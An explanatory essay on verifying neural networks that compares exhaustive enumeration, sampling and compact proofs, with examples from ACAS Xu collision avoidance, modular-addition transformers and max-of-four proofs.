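# Exhaustive Enumeration and Sampling in the Verification of Neural Networks

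## What is claimed when a network is said to behave correctly?

Neural network verification is the study of how to establish that a trained neural network meets a stated requirement. It grew out of software verification and inherited three methods from it. In exhaustive enumeration, an engineer runs the network on every input it could receive and checks each output. In proof, a person or a program shows that something holds for all the inputs without running each one. In sampling, an engineer runs the network on some of the inputs and infers how it behaves on the rest. These methods support different kinds of statement, but the everyday phrase "the network behaves correctly" doesn't distinguish between them.

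### The network as a fixed function

Training adjusts a network's weights, a large collection of numbers, until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The weights are fixed once training stops, so the network is then a function that always gives the same output for the same input. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, writes this function as $f:\mathbb{R}^n\to\mathbb{R}^m$, meaning that it takes $n$ numbers and returns $m$ numbers.

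A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is one of the most common building blocks of neural networks. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x)$. Albarghouthi's smallest example applies a ReLU to $2x+1$, giving $f(x)=\max(0,\,2x+1)$, which maps 3 to 7 and −3 to 0. Larger networks chain many layers of such steps. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) represents the whole chain as one nested function, $f(x)=\phi_K(\phi_{K-1}(\dots\phi_2(x)))$, with one $\phi$ for each layer after the input.

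A transformer is the kind of network behind today's language models. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and its attention layers mix information between positions in the sequence. Its output is a score for each token in the vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next. (Chatbots give different replies to the same prompt mainly because the surrounding software picks the next token partly at random. The scores are still a function of the prompt.)

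### Input space, specification, distribution

To call $f$ correct, someone has to fix two more things, and for some claims a third.

The input space, $X$, is the set of all inputs the network could receive in the setting under discussion. In addition modulo 113, a much-studied toy task, the network receives two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and must output their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more. The input space for this task is the set of all such pairs.

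The specification states precisely which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. $S(x,y)$ means that $y$ is an acceptable output for $x$. Albarghouthi splits a specification into a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. One of the book's examples is a network that steers an aircraft clear of intruders by scoring each possible action and taking the one with the lowest score. The precondition is that the intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and the network's own aircraft is fast. The postcondition is that the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500, which roughly means that the network should not overreact to a distant aircraft.

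Like most specifications, that one covers only a small part of what anyone wants from the system, in this case collision avoidance. For modular addition, the specification is the definition of the task, but nobody has a mathematical definition of recognising cats or translating English into Hindi. Albarghouthi therefore considers a proof of full correctness unrealistic for such tasks, and is among those who find specifications harder to write than to check. Some perception tasks are exceptions. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) considers a network that estimates a camera's offset and viewing angle from an image. A model of how the scene produces images gives the right answer for every image of interest, and a method called Tiler verifies that the network's answers all fall within a stated tolerance. The guarantee covers only the images described by that model.

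If a specification is wrong, proving that a network meets it does not show that the network behaves correctly. In the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, the software writer Hillel Wayne argues that one can prove only that software conforms to a specification, not that it is correct. His own essay illustrates the problem, since one of its example specifications was false for a four-element list, and he noticed only while checking the piece for errors.

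The third ingredient is a distribution, $D$, which assigns each input a probability. The deployment distribution, the distribution of inputs the network receives in real use, matters most in practice. It may differ from the one the engineers tested on.

### Three claims

With these in hand, "the network behaves correctly" comes apart into two claims, and a third expresses that it does not. The universal claim is

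$$\forall x\in X:\; S(x,f(x)).$$

In words, every input in the input space gets an acceptable output. The average-case claim is

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\neg S(x,f(x))\big]\le p,$$

which means that an input drawn from $D$ gets an unacceptable output with probability at most $p$. The quantity on the left is the failure probability. Finally, the existence claim is

$$\exists x\in X:\; \neg S(x,f(x)),$$

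or, at least one input fails. Such an input is a counterexample.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general average-case claim, that the network's expected score under $D$ is at least some bound $b$. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, this is the formula above with $p=1-b$.

| Claim | What proves it | What refutes it |
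|---|---|---|
| Universal | A pass on every input in $X$, or a proof that covers all of $X$ | One failing input |
| Average-case | Running every input and weighting the failures by $D$, or a proof of the bound; a random sample supports it only at a stated level of confidence | An exact failure probability above $p$; a sample with too many failures, again at a stated level of confidence |
| Existence | One failing input | Whatever proves the universal claim |

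The existence claim is the negation of the universal one, so a single counterexample proves the first and refutes the second, and anyone can check it by running the network on that input. The same counterexample refutes an average-case claim only if the failing input alone has probability greater than $p$, which is rare.

Passed tests are much weaker evidence for the universal claim. Suppose an engineer has tested a modular-addition network on 12,768 of the 12,769 possible pairs and every answer was right. A second network could give the same answers on those pairs and a wrong one on the last, so the test results alone cannot show which network the engineer has. Ruling out the second network requires a further assumption. Wayne describes a respectable way to justify one, which relies mostly on proof. The engineer divides the inputs into classes, proves that a function that is right on one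 member of a class is right on all of them, and then tests one member of each.

An average-case claim also has no definite meaning without a specified input distribution. Suppose a modular-addition network fails only when its first number is 0, and always fails then. Its failure probability is 1 in 113, or about 0.9%, if all pairs are equally likely, but 100% if every pair in the deployment distribution begins with 0.

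The universal claim is stronger, since it implies a failure probability of zero under every distribution on $X$. A bound on the failure probability can also imply the universal claim when $X$ has $N$ equally likely members. Each failing input then adds $1/N$ to the failure probability, so proving that the probability is below $1/N$ proves that no input fails. The required bound gets stricter as $N$ grows, so the usefulness of this method depends on $N$.

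### Counting the inputs

Computers store numbers to finite precision and real systems cap the length of a prompt, so in practice the number of possible inputs is finite and can be counted. A test in the source code of the programming language Rust goes through every 32-bit floating-point pattern in about an hour, or a little over a million per second. The times below assume exactly one million inputs per second.

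| Input space | Size | Time at a million runs a second |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs for addition modulo 113 | $113^2 = 12{,}769$ | a hundredth of a second |
| Four-token sequences, vocabulary of 64 | $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ | 17 seconds |
| One 32-bit number | $2^{32}\approx 4.3$ billion | 72 minutes |
| Two 32-bit numbers | $2^{64}\approx 1.8\times10^{19}$ | 580,000 years |
| Ten-token prompts, vocabulary of 50,000 | $50{,}000^{10}\approx 10^{47}$ | $3\times10^{33}$ years |
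| Greyscale images, 28 by 28 pixels, 256 levels | $256^{784}\approx 10^{1{,}888}$ | $4\times10^{1{,}874}$ years |

Researchers do work at the top of this table. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on 30% of the 12,769 pairs and tested them on the rest. The four-token row comes from Gross and colleagues, whose networks pick the largest of four numbers. Four was the longest sequence length they could feasibly enumerate. Enumerating every value of one 32-bit input is still ordinary engineering. *RLibm-MultiRound* (Park, Kim and Nagarakatte, 2025) describes a method for building mathematical functions that computes the range of acceptable results for every input.

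Exhaustive testing abruptly becomes impractical as inputs grow. In *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia*, Mikaitis, Giordano and Rizyal (2025) measure the errors of functions such as $e^x$ and $\sin x$. They find exhaustive testing feasible for a function of one 32-bit number but impractical for a function of two. They think even a single 64-bit input may be too much, unless the function has a narrow range of meaningful inputs. More hardware extends the limit only a little. A million machines would cut the 580,000 years to seven months, but the ten-token prompts, each only as long as a short sentence, would still take about $3\times10^{27}$ years.

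Most possible images look like static, and how a network labels them arguably doesn't matter. Albarghouthi's book makes a similar point about global properties, which cover the whole input space. Its example is the requirement that two networks agree on every possible image, which is so strong that it is very unlikely to hold. The usual alternative is a local property, which covers all inputs in a small region around one given input. For example, a local property might require that the label of one handwritten digit stay the same when each pixel changes by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

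A local property is a more sensible specification, but it is still a universal claim, and the set of images it covers, though smaller, is still far too large to enumerate. On a scale of 256 grey levels, 0.1 is 25 levels in either direction, so each pixel has between 26 and 51 permitted values (fewer for pixels near black or white). Over 784 pixels, that gives between $10^{1{,}109}$ and $10^{1{,}339}$ images around a single digit.

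### Dijkstra's multiplier

The contrast between finding failures and ruling them out comes from software testing, and its classic statement is in Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). His university in Eindhoven had a computer with circuitry for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Checking the multiplier exhaustively would have meant trying all $2^{54}$, or about $1.8\times10^{16}$, possible multiplications. At some tens of microseconds each, that would have taken more than 10,000 years. In a companion text, *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra assumed $2^{14}$ multiplications a second and got 30,000 years.

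Dijkstra observed that the multiplier would perform only a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications in its working life, and strictly speaking only those had to come out right. But nobody knew in advance which ones they would be, and a programmer who writes "the product" of two variables is relying on all of them. So he demanded the universal claim. His reason was ignorance of the inputs, so someone who knows the deployment distribution well and can tolerate an occasional error may reasonably settle for an average-case claim.

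Sampling could not give Dijkstra what he wanted, because it might miss whole classes of critical multiplications. He therefore concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". *Software Engineering Techniques* (Buxton and Randell, 1970), the report of a NATO conference in Rome in October 1969, records him making the same remark in a discussion where the computer scientist Alan Perlis took nearly the opposite view. Perlis thought that a number of properly studied test cases would exhaust the problem, and that the difficulty lay in isolating the right ones.

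As Wayne points out, the slogan is too strong if taken literally, because passing a test on every member of a finite set does show the absence of bugs on that set. Dijkstra knew this, and his objection was that testing the Eindhoven multiplier exhaustively would take 10,000 years. It would now take about seven months at a billion multiplications a second, a modest rate for a modern processor. But the same processor would need some $10^{22}$ years to check a multiplier for two 64-bit integers, so his objection still holds for larger inputs.

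Dijkstra's solution was to stop treating the multiplier as a black box. A black-box method uses only a system's inputs and outputs, while a white-box method also uses its internals, which in a neural network are the weights. He wanted programmers to write programs whose structure made them easy to prove correct. The analogy with networks is weaker here, because nobody writes a network's weights by hand. An engineer with white-box access can read every weight and still not know why the network produces the outputs it does.

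### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and tries to determine whether the property holds. A sound verifier never declares a false property true. A complete verifier, given enough time, reaches an answer for every property it receives. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier to return only genuine counterexamples.

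Another common usage can cause confusion. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, explains soundness as the absence of missed failures and completeness as the absence of false alarms. For a verifier that must answer yes or no, the two usages are nearly equivalent. Many verifiers, however, can also answer "unknown". That answer makes a verifier incomplete but not unsound, so one that always gave it would be sound but useless.

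Exhaustive enumeration of a finite input space is both sound and complete, provided the run finishes. Random testing never raises a false alarm, since any failure it finds is real, but after a million passed tests the verdict on a universal claim is still "unknown", and reporting "holds" would be unsound. The word "verification" can also cover claims that are not universal. Huang and colleagues reserve the term for methods with provable guarantees, but where a mathematical proof is too hard they accept a statistical guarantee that quantifies the tolerated error.

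## What does running every input establish?

A completed enumeration is a proof by cases. When a network's inputs can all be listed, it is the most direct way to establish a universal claim. Gross and colleagues give such a brute-force proof for their networks that pick the largest of four numbers. The method can be used without a theory of how the network works, but it needs a finite list of inputs, and for many networks getting that list is the hard part.

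### The procedure and what it yields

An engineer fixes the input space $X$ and the specification $S$. A program then runs the network on every input in $X$ and stores each input on which the network violates $S$. If $X$ has $N$ members and one run takes compute time $c$, running them all takes about $N\times c$. The size and design of the network affect this total only through $c$.

The result is the complete set of failures, $F$. If $F$ is empty, the universal claim is true. Otherwise the engineer has every counterexample and the exact number of them, and can compute the failure probability for any distribution $D$ over the same inputs:

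$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\neg S(x,f(x))\big]=\sum_{x\in F}D(x).$$

This figure has no margin of error. If better data about $D$ arrive later, the engineer redoes the sum without running the network again.

Many verifiers stop at the first counterexample, which can hide how widespread a fault is. ACAS Xu, the source of Albarghouthi's aircraft example, is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks score five possible actions, and the lowest score wins. One requirement is that doing nothing must never get the highest score when the intruder is distant and much slower. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that 34 of the system's 45 networks violate this requirement. For one of them, a verifier returns a single failing input, while the paper's counting method puts the violation rate at 2.35% or more, which is at least 23,547 points on a grid with three decimal places.

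### Running the network as deployed

The program should run the network exactly as it will run in service, because computers round their arithmetic. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different chips and software libraries add in different orders. Strictly, the results of an enumeration apply only to machines that do the arithmetic the same way.

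*Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which the order of addition cannot change the result. The usual 32-bit floating-point format stores whole numbers exactly up to $2^{24}$, about 16.8 million. Suppose all the terms in a neuron's sum are whole multiples of one small binary fraction, and their absolute values add up to at most $2^{24}$ of those units. Then no partial sum needs rounding (barring extremely large or small units). If every neuron meets the condition on every input, one enumeration is a proof for any order of addition.

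Their networks meet it easily because a language model wrote the weights directly, mostly as small whole numbers. One network does five operations on pairs of 8-bit numbers, and running all 327,680 possible inputs took 4.5 seconds. Another gives the day of the week for any date from 1600 to 2399. Its first version was wrong by one day on every date because the language model had written one constant as 4 instead of 5. After the constant was corrected, the network gave the right day for every date, in a run that took 8 seconds.

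Trained weights are rarely so tidy, so for other weights Bhattacharjee and colleagues bound the total rounding error and check that the network's output is farther from the decision threshold than that bound. Both arguments depend on using at least 32-bit arithmetic throughout. Their maze-solving network is exact in 32 bits, but running it in 16 bits to save time produces wrong distances starting at 684 steps.

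### Rounding an aircraft's sensors

Sensor readings such as distances and angles are effectively real numbers, with too many possible values to list. In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) address this by changing the system, adding a step that rounds the inputs before they reach the network, both in the test and in flight.

The idea suits ACAS Xu because of how its networks came about. The designers first computed a table of scores for each possible advisory (turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or do nothing) in each of millions of situations. The table took up two gigabytes, too much for practical flight hardware, so other researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate it in 2.4 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft reach the same altitude, and it receives the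 remaining five quantities as inputs. Jia and Rinard round those five to the values in a table of this kind:

- 32 distances to the intruder
- 41 angles to the intruder
- 41 headings of the intruder
- 4 speeds of the network's own aircraft
- 4 speeds of the intruder

That gives $32\times41\times41\times4\times4=860{,}672$ states. Write $q$ for the rounding step and $f$ for the network. The deployed system computes

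$$f^q(x)=f(q(x)).$$

Whatever the sensors read, $q(x)$ is one of the 860,672 states, so the enumeration has already produced the network's output. A finite run therefore covers infinitely many real inputs. Without the rounding step, the same run would not establish what the network does between grid points.

Jia and Rinard trained a small network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons and a large one with seven layers of 100. They compared enumeration with ReluVal, a verifier that analyses a network's internal computation, on a property that many verifiers are slow to check.

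| Method | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal, one property, several processor cores | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| All 860,672 states, one core | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |
| Only the 60 states inside the property's limits | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |

ReluVal took about 275 times as long on the large network as on the small one, while enumeration took only 2.3 times as long. These figures aren't quite comparable, because ReluVal was working on the network without rounding, which is a harder problem. The outputs from the full enumeration can also be reused to check any other property of the same inputs, with little extra computation.

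The paper's claim of a speed-up of "tens of thousands of times" depends on the 60-state shortcut, which omits some states that readings covered by the property can round to. The property covers angles to the intruder from −0.40 to −0.14 radians. The grid spacing is about 0.157, so a reading of −0.40 rounds to −0.47, which is outside those limits and so not among the 60 states. Only the full run includes all the states needed. With the full run, the speed-up is about 200 times for the large network and less than two times for the small one.

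Rounding does not affect accuracy at the grid points. There the small network recommends the same action as the table in 96.87% of states and the large one in 98.54%. The remaining disagreements, roughly 27,000 and 12,600, come from training. Between grid points, rounding can shift an angle by up to 4.5 degrees and, within the table's range, a speed by up to 25 feet per second. Jia and Rinard consider this acceptable because earlier simulations found that looking up the nearest table entry gave effective advice. They did not simulate flights with their own networks, which are stand-ins because the original training data were unavailable to them for regulatory reasons.

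A finer grid would reduce the rounding, but the number of runs would grow quickly. Halving the spacing of all five inputs multiplies the number of states by about 32. Halving it four times gives some $9\times10^{11}$ states, which would take about ten days to run on one core at a million runs a second. Enumeration is infeasible for networks with many inputs. Even if every pixel of a 28-by-28 image were rounded to black or white, there would be about $10^{236}$ images to run.

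### Wrong specifications and unlisted inputs

An enumeration checks the specification as written, including any mistakes. Jia and Rinard first describe their test property as requiring a "strong left" advisory and later as requiring "weak right". This is probably a slip in the text, but a program that checked for the wrong advisory would return an exact but useless answer. If the engineer has stored all the outputs and not just the failures, a program can check a corrected specification in moments without rerunning the network. Five scores for each of 860,672 states take up only about 17 megabytes.

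Inputs outside $X$ are a separate problem because they usually can't be detected from the network's output. The day-of-week network of Bhattacharjee and colleagues returns some weekday even for a date that does not exist. They therefore add a simple input check where a network needs one, such as confirming that the date is real. In the aircraft networks, rounding partly replaces this check because it turns every reading into a listed state. But a reading far outside the table's range then gets the advice for a quite different situation.

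### From single answers to whole flights

ACAS Xu is designed to avoid collisions, and whether a collision occurs depends on a series of advisories. Each advisory affects where the aircraft will be a second later, and so changes the network's next input. Engineers call a property of a single run of the network open-loop, and a property of the network and aircraft acting on each other closed-loop. Even if the network's individual outputs satisfy every open-loop property on the engineer's list, a collision may still be possible.

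Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, extend enumeration to the closed loop by working backwards:

1. They divide all the collision states, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, into 1,267,200 small regions.
2. For each region, they compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. They run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and keep only the states in which the network would have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
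4. They repeat this, second by second, until no earlier states remain or until they reach a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range.

If no chain reaches back that far, the rounded system is safe. If one does, they replay it without rounding. If the collision disappears in the replay, they make the rounding finer and try again.

The search usually found a collision in under a minute, and the unrounded system had collisions too. In one example, the intruder comes into range and the network immediately commands a turn, but the aircraft is too slow to get clear. None of the network's answers in that sequence looks wrong on its own. In a more worrying example, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system steers it back into that path.

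Bak and Tran could not prove safety over the full range of speeds, but they did prove it with the system's own aircraft limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, which took 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes on a large server. Just below that range, at 964.1 feet per second, they found another collision in the unrounded system. They also proved safety, in about a minute, with the system's own aircraft fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. Both proofs hold for the rounded system, with collisions checked once a second, and they assume perfect sensors, a pilot who obeys instantly and an intruder that flies straight. These assumptions weaken the proofs but strengthen the counterexamples, since sensor noise and pilot delay cannot have caused the collisions.

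Random simulation found far fewer of these cases. With both aircraft staying at the same altitude, 1.5 million random encounters produced about 17 collisions on average. With the altitude gap closing, 150 million encounters produced about seven. In the same-altitude simulations, the own aircraft's speed never exceeded 452.3 feet per second in a collision, while the backward search found a collision at 881.6.

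### The same answers by different routes

A complete table also does not show how the network gets its answers. Modular addition is the standard example. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59, which has only $59^2=3{,}481$ possible inputs. They kept only runs with perfect accuracy on the held-out pairs and concluded that these networks used at least two algorithms.

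Both algorithms place the numbers 0 to 58 around a circle, so that a number $a$ sits at the angle $wa$, where $w=2\pi k/59$ for some whole number $k$. The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the two angles, much as one works out that three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. This requires multiplying coordinates, which attention layers can do. Each candidate answer $c$ then gets the score

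$$\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead. All pairs with the same sum modulo 59 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which thin slice of the disc the midpoint lies in. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLUs compute easily. The score is

$$\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

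The extra factor is a weakness because it shrinks all the scores towards zero when $a$ and $b$ lie almost opposite each other, which puts their midpoint near the centre. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of $k$. When Zhong and colleagues reduced one Pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell from 100% to 32.8%.

The Clock and Pizza algorithms produce identical tables of final answers. Recording the scores as well gives some evidence of which algorithm a network uses, because in the Pizza algorithm the correct answer's score depends on the difference between $a$ and $b$. In one network without ordinary attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. Networks with stronger attention tended towards the Clock.

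Later work disputes how deep the difference goes. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one general method, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates and the network combines the sets. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and found the Pizza's disc of midpoints inside it. But networks that receive the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, formed a different shape, a torus (the surface of a ring). Calling the two algorithms unrelated may therefore overstate the difference, although the internals of networks trained on this task still vary. Both sides of the dispute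 needed evidence beyond the networks' final answers.

Running every input can leave a network's mechanism unsettled, even when the table of inputs and outputs is tiny. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on exclusive or, which has a four-row table and outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 different parts of the network that each reproduce the table perfectly. On average, each part could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in 535.8 ways.

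The mechanism matters once somebody alters the network. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 with two different learning rules. Both gave the same circle-based algorithm, but one spread it over the equivalent of about 154 of a layer's 256 neurons and the other over about 254. The widely spread version coped better when the researchers deleted neurons, while the concentrated one learned subtraction about twice as fast. (Their accuracies on held-out pairs differed slightly, at 99.8% and 97.6%, so the two tables were close but not identical.)

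If one network is correct on every input, that is no reason to expect the same of another. Most of the training runs by Zhong and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on the held-out pairs, but some did not, and the researchers discarded those. Anyone who retrains a network has to test it on every input again.

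## Can a proof cover every input without running each one?

A proof can cover every input without running each one if a single step proves the claim for many inputs at once. For a trained network, such a step must use a fact about how the weights produce the outputs. Gross and colleagues looked for such facts and turned them into compact proofs, which take much less computation to check than running the network on every input.

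The main experiment uses 151 transformers that pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, each trained from a different random start. They have only a single attention layer between the input and the output scores. Training used 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible, and the trained networks are right on 99.92% of all sequences on average. Because the researchers knew the true accuracy from enumeration, they could compare every proven bound with it.

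### A theorem and a computation

Each proof combines a theorem with a computation. The theorem is about a procedure $C$ that takes a network's weights and returns a number, and it holds whatever the weights are:

$$C(M)\le \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[M(x)=\max(x)\big]\qquad\text{for every network } M \text{ of this design.}$$

Here $D$ makes all sequences equally likely. The computation is a run of $C$ on the weights of one particular network. If it returns 0.95, that network is right on at least 95% of sequences. The theorem needs to be proved only once, on paper, and it also covers networks that nobody has trained yet. Each new network only requires running $C$ again.

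The run accounts for nearly all of a proof's length, so Gross and colleagues measure length in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. This measure counts only the computation needed to check the proof. Lead author Jason Gross told Filan (2025), in *40*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, that it leaves out the time people spend studying the network. A compact proof may therefore have taken months to find.

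Two procedures satisfy the theorem trivially. One always returns 0, a valid but useless lower bound on accuracy, and the other runs every input and returns the exact accuracy. Someone who knows nothing about the network can also run half the inputs and count the rest as wrong, which proves a lower bound of at most 50%. An explanation of the network is useful here only if it makes it possible to prove a higher bound with the same amount of computation, or the same bound with less.

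These proofs have a gap because the theorems are about exact real numbers, while the computation and the network both use rounded ones. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can bound the difference, but leave that to future work.

### How the networks pick the largest number

An attention layer gives each number in the sequence a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the numbers' contributions to the output scores. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller. In the sequence [3, 17, 40, 9], 40 therefore has around two trillion times the weight of 17. If the second-largest number were 39 instead of 17, 40 would have only about 3.4 times its weight.

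Each number then mostly raises the score for itself, so the network copies the number with the most weight. Copying becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of sequences consist entirely of such numbers. The last number also affects the scores through a direct path that bypasses the attention layer, but this effect is small, as is the effect of the order of the numbers.

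### Sequences with three distinct numbers

The proof that Gross and colleagues call cubic uses very little of this explanation. It relies on the fact that the scores are a weighted average plus a contribution from the last number.

Take [3, 17, 40, 9] again, and pick any wrong answer, say 17. Write $a_x$ for the attention on the number $x$ before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, and $d_x$ for how far $x$'s contribution favours the wrong answer over 40. Write $e$ for the same quantity on the direct path, which depends only on the last number, 9. The network scores 40 above 17 exactly when

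$$\frac{a_3d_3+a_{17}d_{17}+a_{40}d_{40}+a_9d_9}{a_3+a_{17}+a_{40}+a_9}+e<0.$$

The denominator is positive, so multiplying by it leaves a plain sum. With $u_x=a_x(d_x+e)$, the condition becomes

$$u_3+u_{17}+u_{40}+u_9<0.$$

For the sequence [3, 3, 40, 9] the sum is $2u_3+u_{40}+u_9$, and for [17, 17, 40, 9] it is $2u_{17}+u_{40}+u_9$. The sum for [3, 17, 40, 9] is the average of these two. If both are negative, their average is negative too, and the same argument works for every other wrong answer. So if the network is right on the first two sequences, it must also be right on [3, 17, 40, 9], and we don't need to run it on that sequence to check.

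This simple version ignores the order of the numbers. The actual proof accounts for order by assuming the least favourable arrangement. This leaves only what Gross and colleagues call pure sequences to check. These contain at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. All other sequences are mixtures of pure ones.

The saving is modest for four numbers but enormous for longer sequences. There are $64^{10}$, or about $10^{18}$, sequences of ten numbers. A pure case is fixed by its three numbers and by how many times the third one appears, which gives at most $64^3\times10$, or about 2.6 million, cases. The researchers trained further networks on longer sequences and reported these averages:

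| Sequence length | FLOPs, every input | FLOPs, cubic proof | Accuracy | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $2^{47}$ | $2^{25}$ | 99.92% | 95.3% |
| 5 | $2^{54}$ | $2^{26}$ | 99.90% | 94.1% |
| 10 | $2^{86}$ | $2^{28}$ | 99.88% | 91.4% |
| 20 | $2^{148}$ | $2^{29}$ | 99.5% | 88.4% |

For lengths above four, the accuracy column gives estimates from samples, because no one could run all the inputs. At length 20, enumeration would take about $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes.

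A proven accuracy of 95.3% is a lower bound. The network is wrong on less than 0.1% of cases, and the proof can't determine whether it is right on the rest of the other 4.7%. The result holds for every case the proof does settle. As with a full enumeration, an engineer can reweight the cases for another distribution, but the bound will be poor if that distribution favours the unsettled ones.

### Cheaper proofs and weaker bounds

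To run in less than cubic time, a proof has to avoid checking every combination of three numbers, and the sub-cubic proofs do this by using more of the explanation. If the other numbers are all well below the largest, they get little attention, so the proof treats them as a group and assumes the worst case among them. If the second-largest number is too close to the largest, the proof counts the sequence as wrong without analyzing it further.

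Splitting a calculation into separate parts can make a bound much looser. Suppose a proof needs the smallest possible value of $f(x,y)+g(y,z)$, but trying every combination of $x$, $y$ and $z$ would take too much computation. Adding the separate minima of $f$ and $g$ gives a valid lower bound, but the bound may be too low because the minima can come from different values of $y$, which can't occur together. If $f=10y$ and $g=-10y$, with $y$ equal to 0 or 1, the true sum is always 0, yet the separate minima add up to −10. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by first moving the average effect of $y$ from $g$ into $f$. This gives the exact answer in the toy example. In the sub-cubic proof, it raises the bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with the same reported amount of computation.

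Other variants simplify the network's internal tables. The table of attention between pairs of numbers has 64 rows and 64 columns, but it is nearly rank one, meaning that a single column multiplied by a single row reproduces almost all of it. The main component is about 620 times as large as the next. A low-rank proof computes the main component and bounds what is left over. These are the reported figures for sequences of four, averaged over the 151 networks:

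| Proof | FLOPs | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 |
| Low-rank attention | $2^{22}$ | 0.675 |
| Low-rank direct path | $2^{21}$ | 0.633 |
| Low-rank attention and direct path | $2^{21}$ | 0.610 |
| Attention checked in time proportional to its weights | $2^{21}$ | 0.316 |
| The same for attention and direct path | $2^{21}$ | 0.283 |

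On networks this small, the low-rank variants need no less compute than the plain sub-cubic proof, but their compute grows more slowly as networks get larger. The accuracy they can prove depends heavily on how the proof bounds the remainder left by the low-rank approximation. With a standard method of bounding the remainder for the direct path, the proven accuracy falls to 0.00000338, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

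### Assuming the worst about the unexplained parts

Researchers often test whether part of a network matters by ablating it, or replacing its output with zero or an average value. When Gross and colleagues set the effect of order on attention to zero, average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%, so by the usual standard order is irrelevant to these networks.

A proof must allow for the possibility that whatever the explanation leaves out takes its most harmful value on every input. The researchers call this a pessimal ablation. An effect that is harmless in practice can still lower the bound, unless somebody shows with little computation that it stays harmless.

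They also measure each proof's unexplained dimensionality, which is the number of free parameters that remain once one accepts the structure the proof assumes. Running every input assumes no structure, so all 64 scores for each of the $64^4$ sequences remain unexplained, a total of $2^{30}$ numbers. The cubic proof leaves about $2^{14}$ and the low-rank attention proof about $2^{12}$. Shorter proofs generally leave less unexplained, which is consistent with the idea that writing a short proof requires understanding the model. The researchers call the correlation suggestive.

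Across all 102 of the proof strategies, more understanding goes with worse bounds. The shortest proofs use the most explanation and also throw away the most detail. Within one type of proof, however, more understanding goes with better bounds. The closer a network's attention table is to rank one, the better the bound. So a weak bound can come from a wrong explanation, or from a right one that simplifies too much.

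### Why small errors become useless bounds

Noise was the hardest part to compress. The attention table is a product of four matrices, each of which is also close to something simple. Simplifying the four matrices separately, without ever multiplying them out, would take less computation. When Gross and colleagues tried this, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the accuracy bound was worthless.

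A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the leftover entries in each matrix are about the same size, with random signs. Each entry of a product is a sum of 32 terms, because these networks represent each number with 32 coordinates. Random signs mostly cancel, so the sum is typically about $\sqrt{32}$, or 5.7, times as large as one term. If all the signs agreed, it would be 32 times as large as one term, or about 5.7 times the typical sum. Multiplying four matrices involves three rounds of sums, so the worst case is about $5.7^3$, or 180, times as large as the typical case. In a deeper network, this ratio would grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

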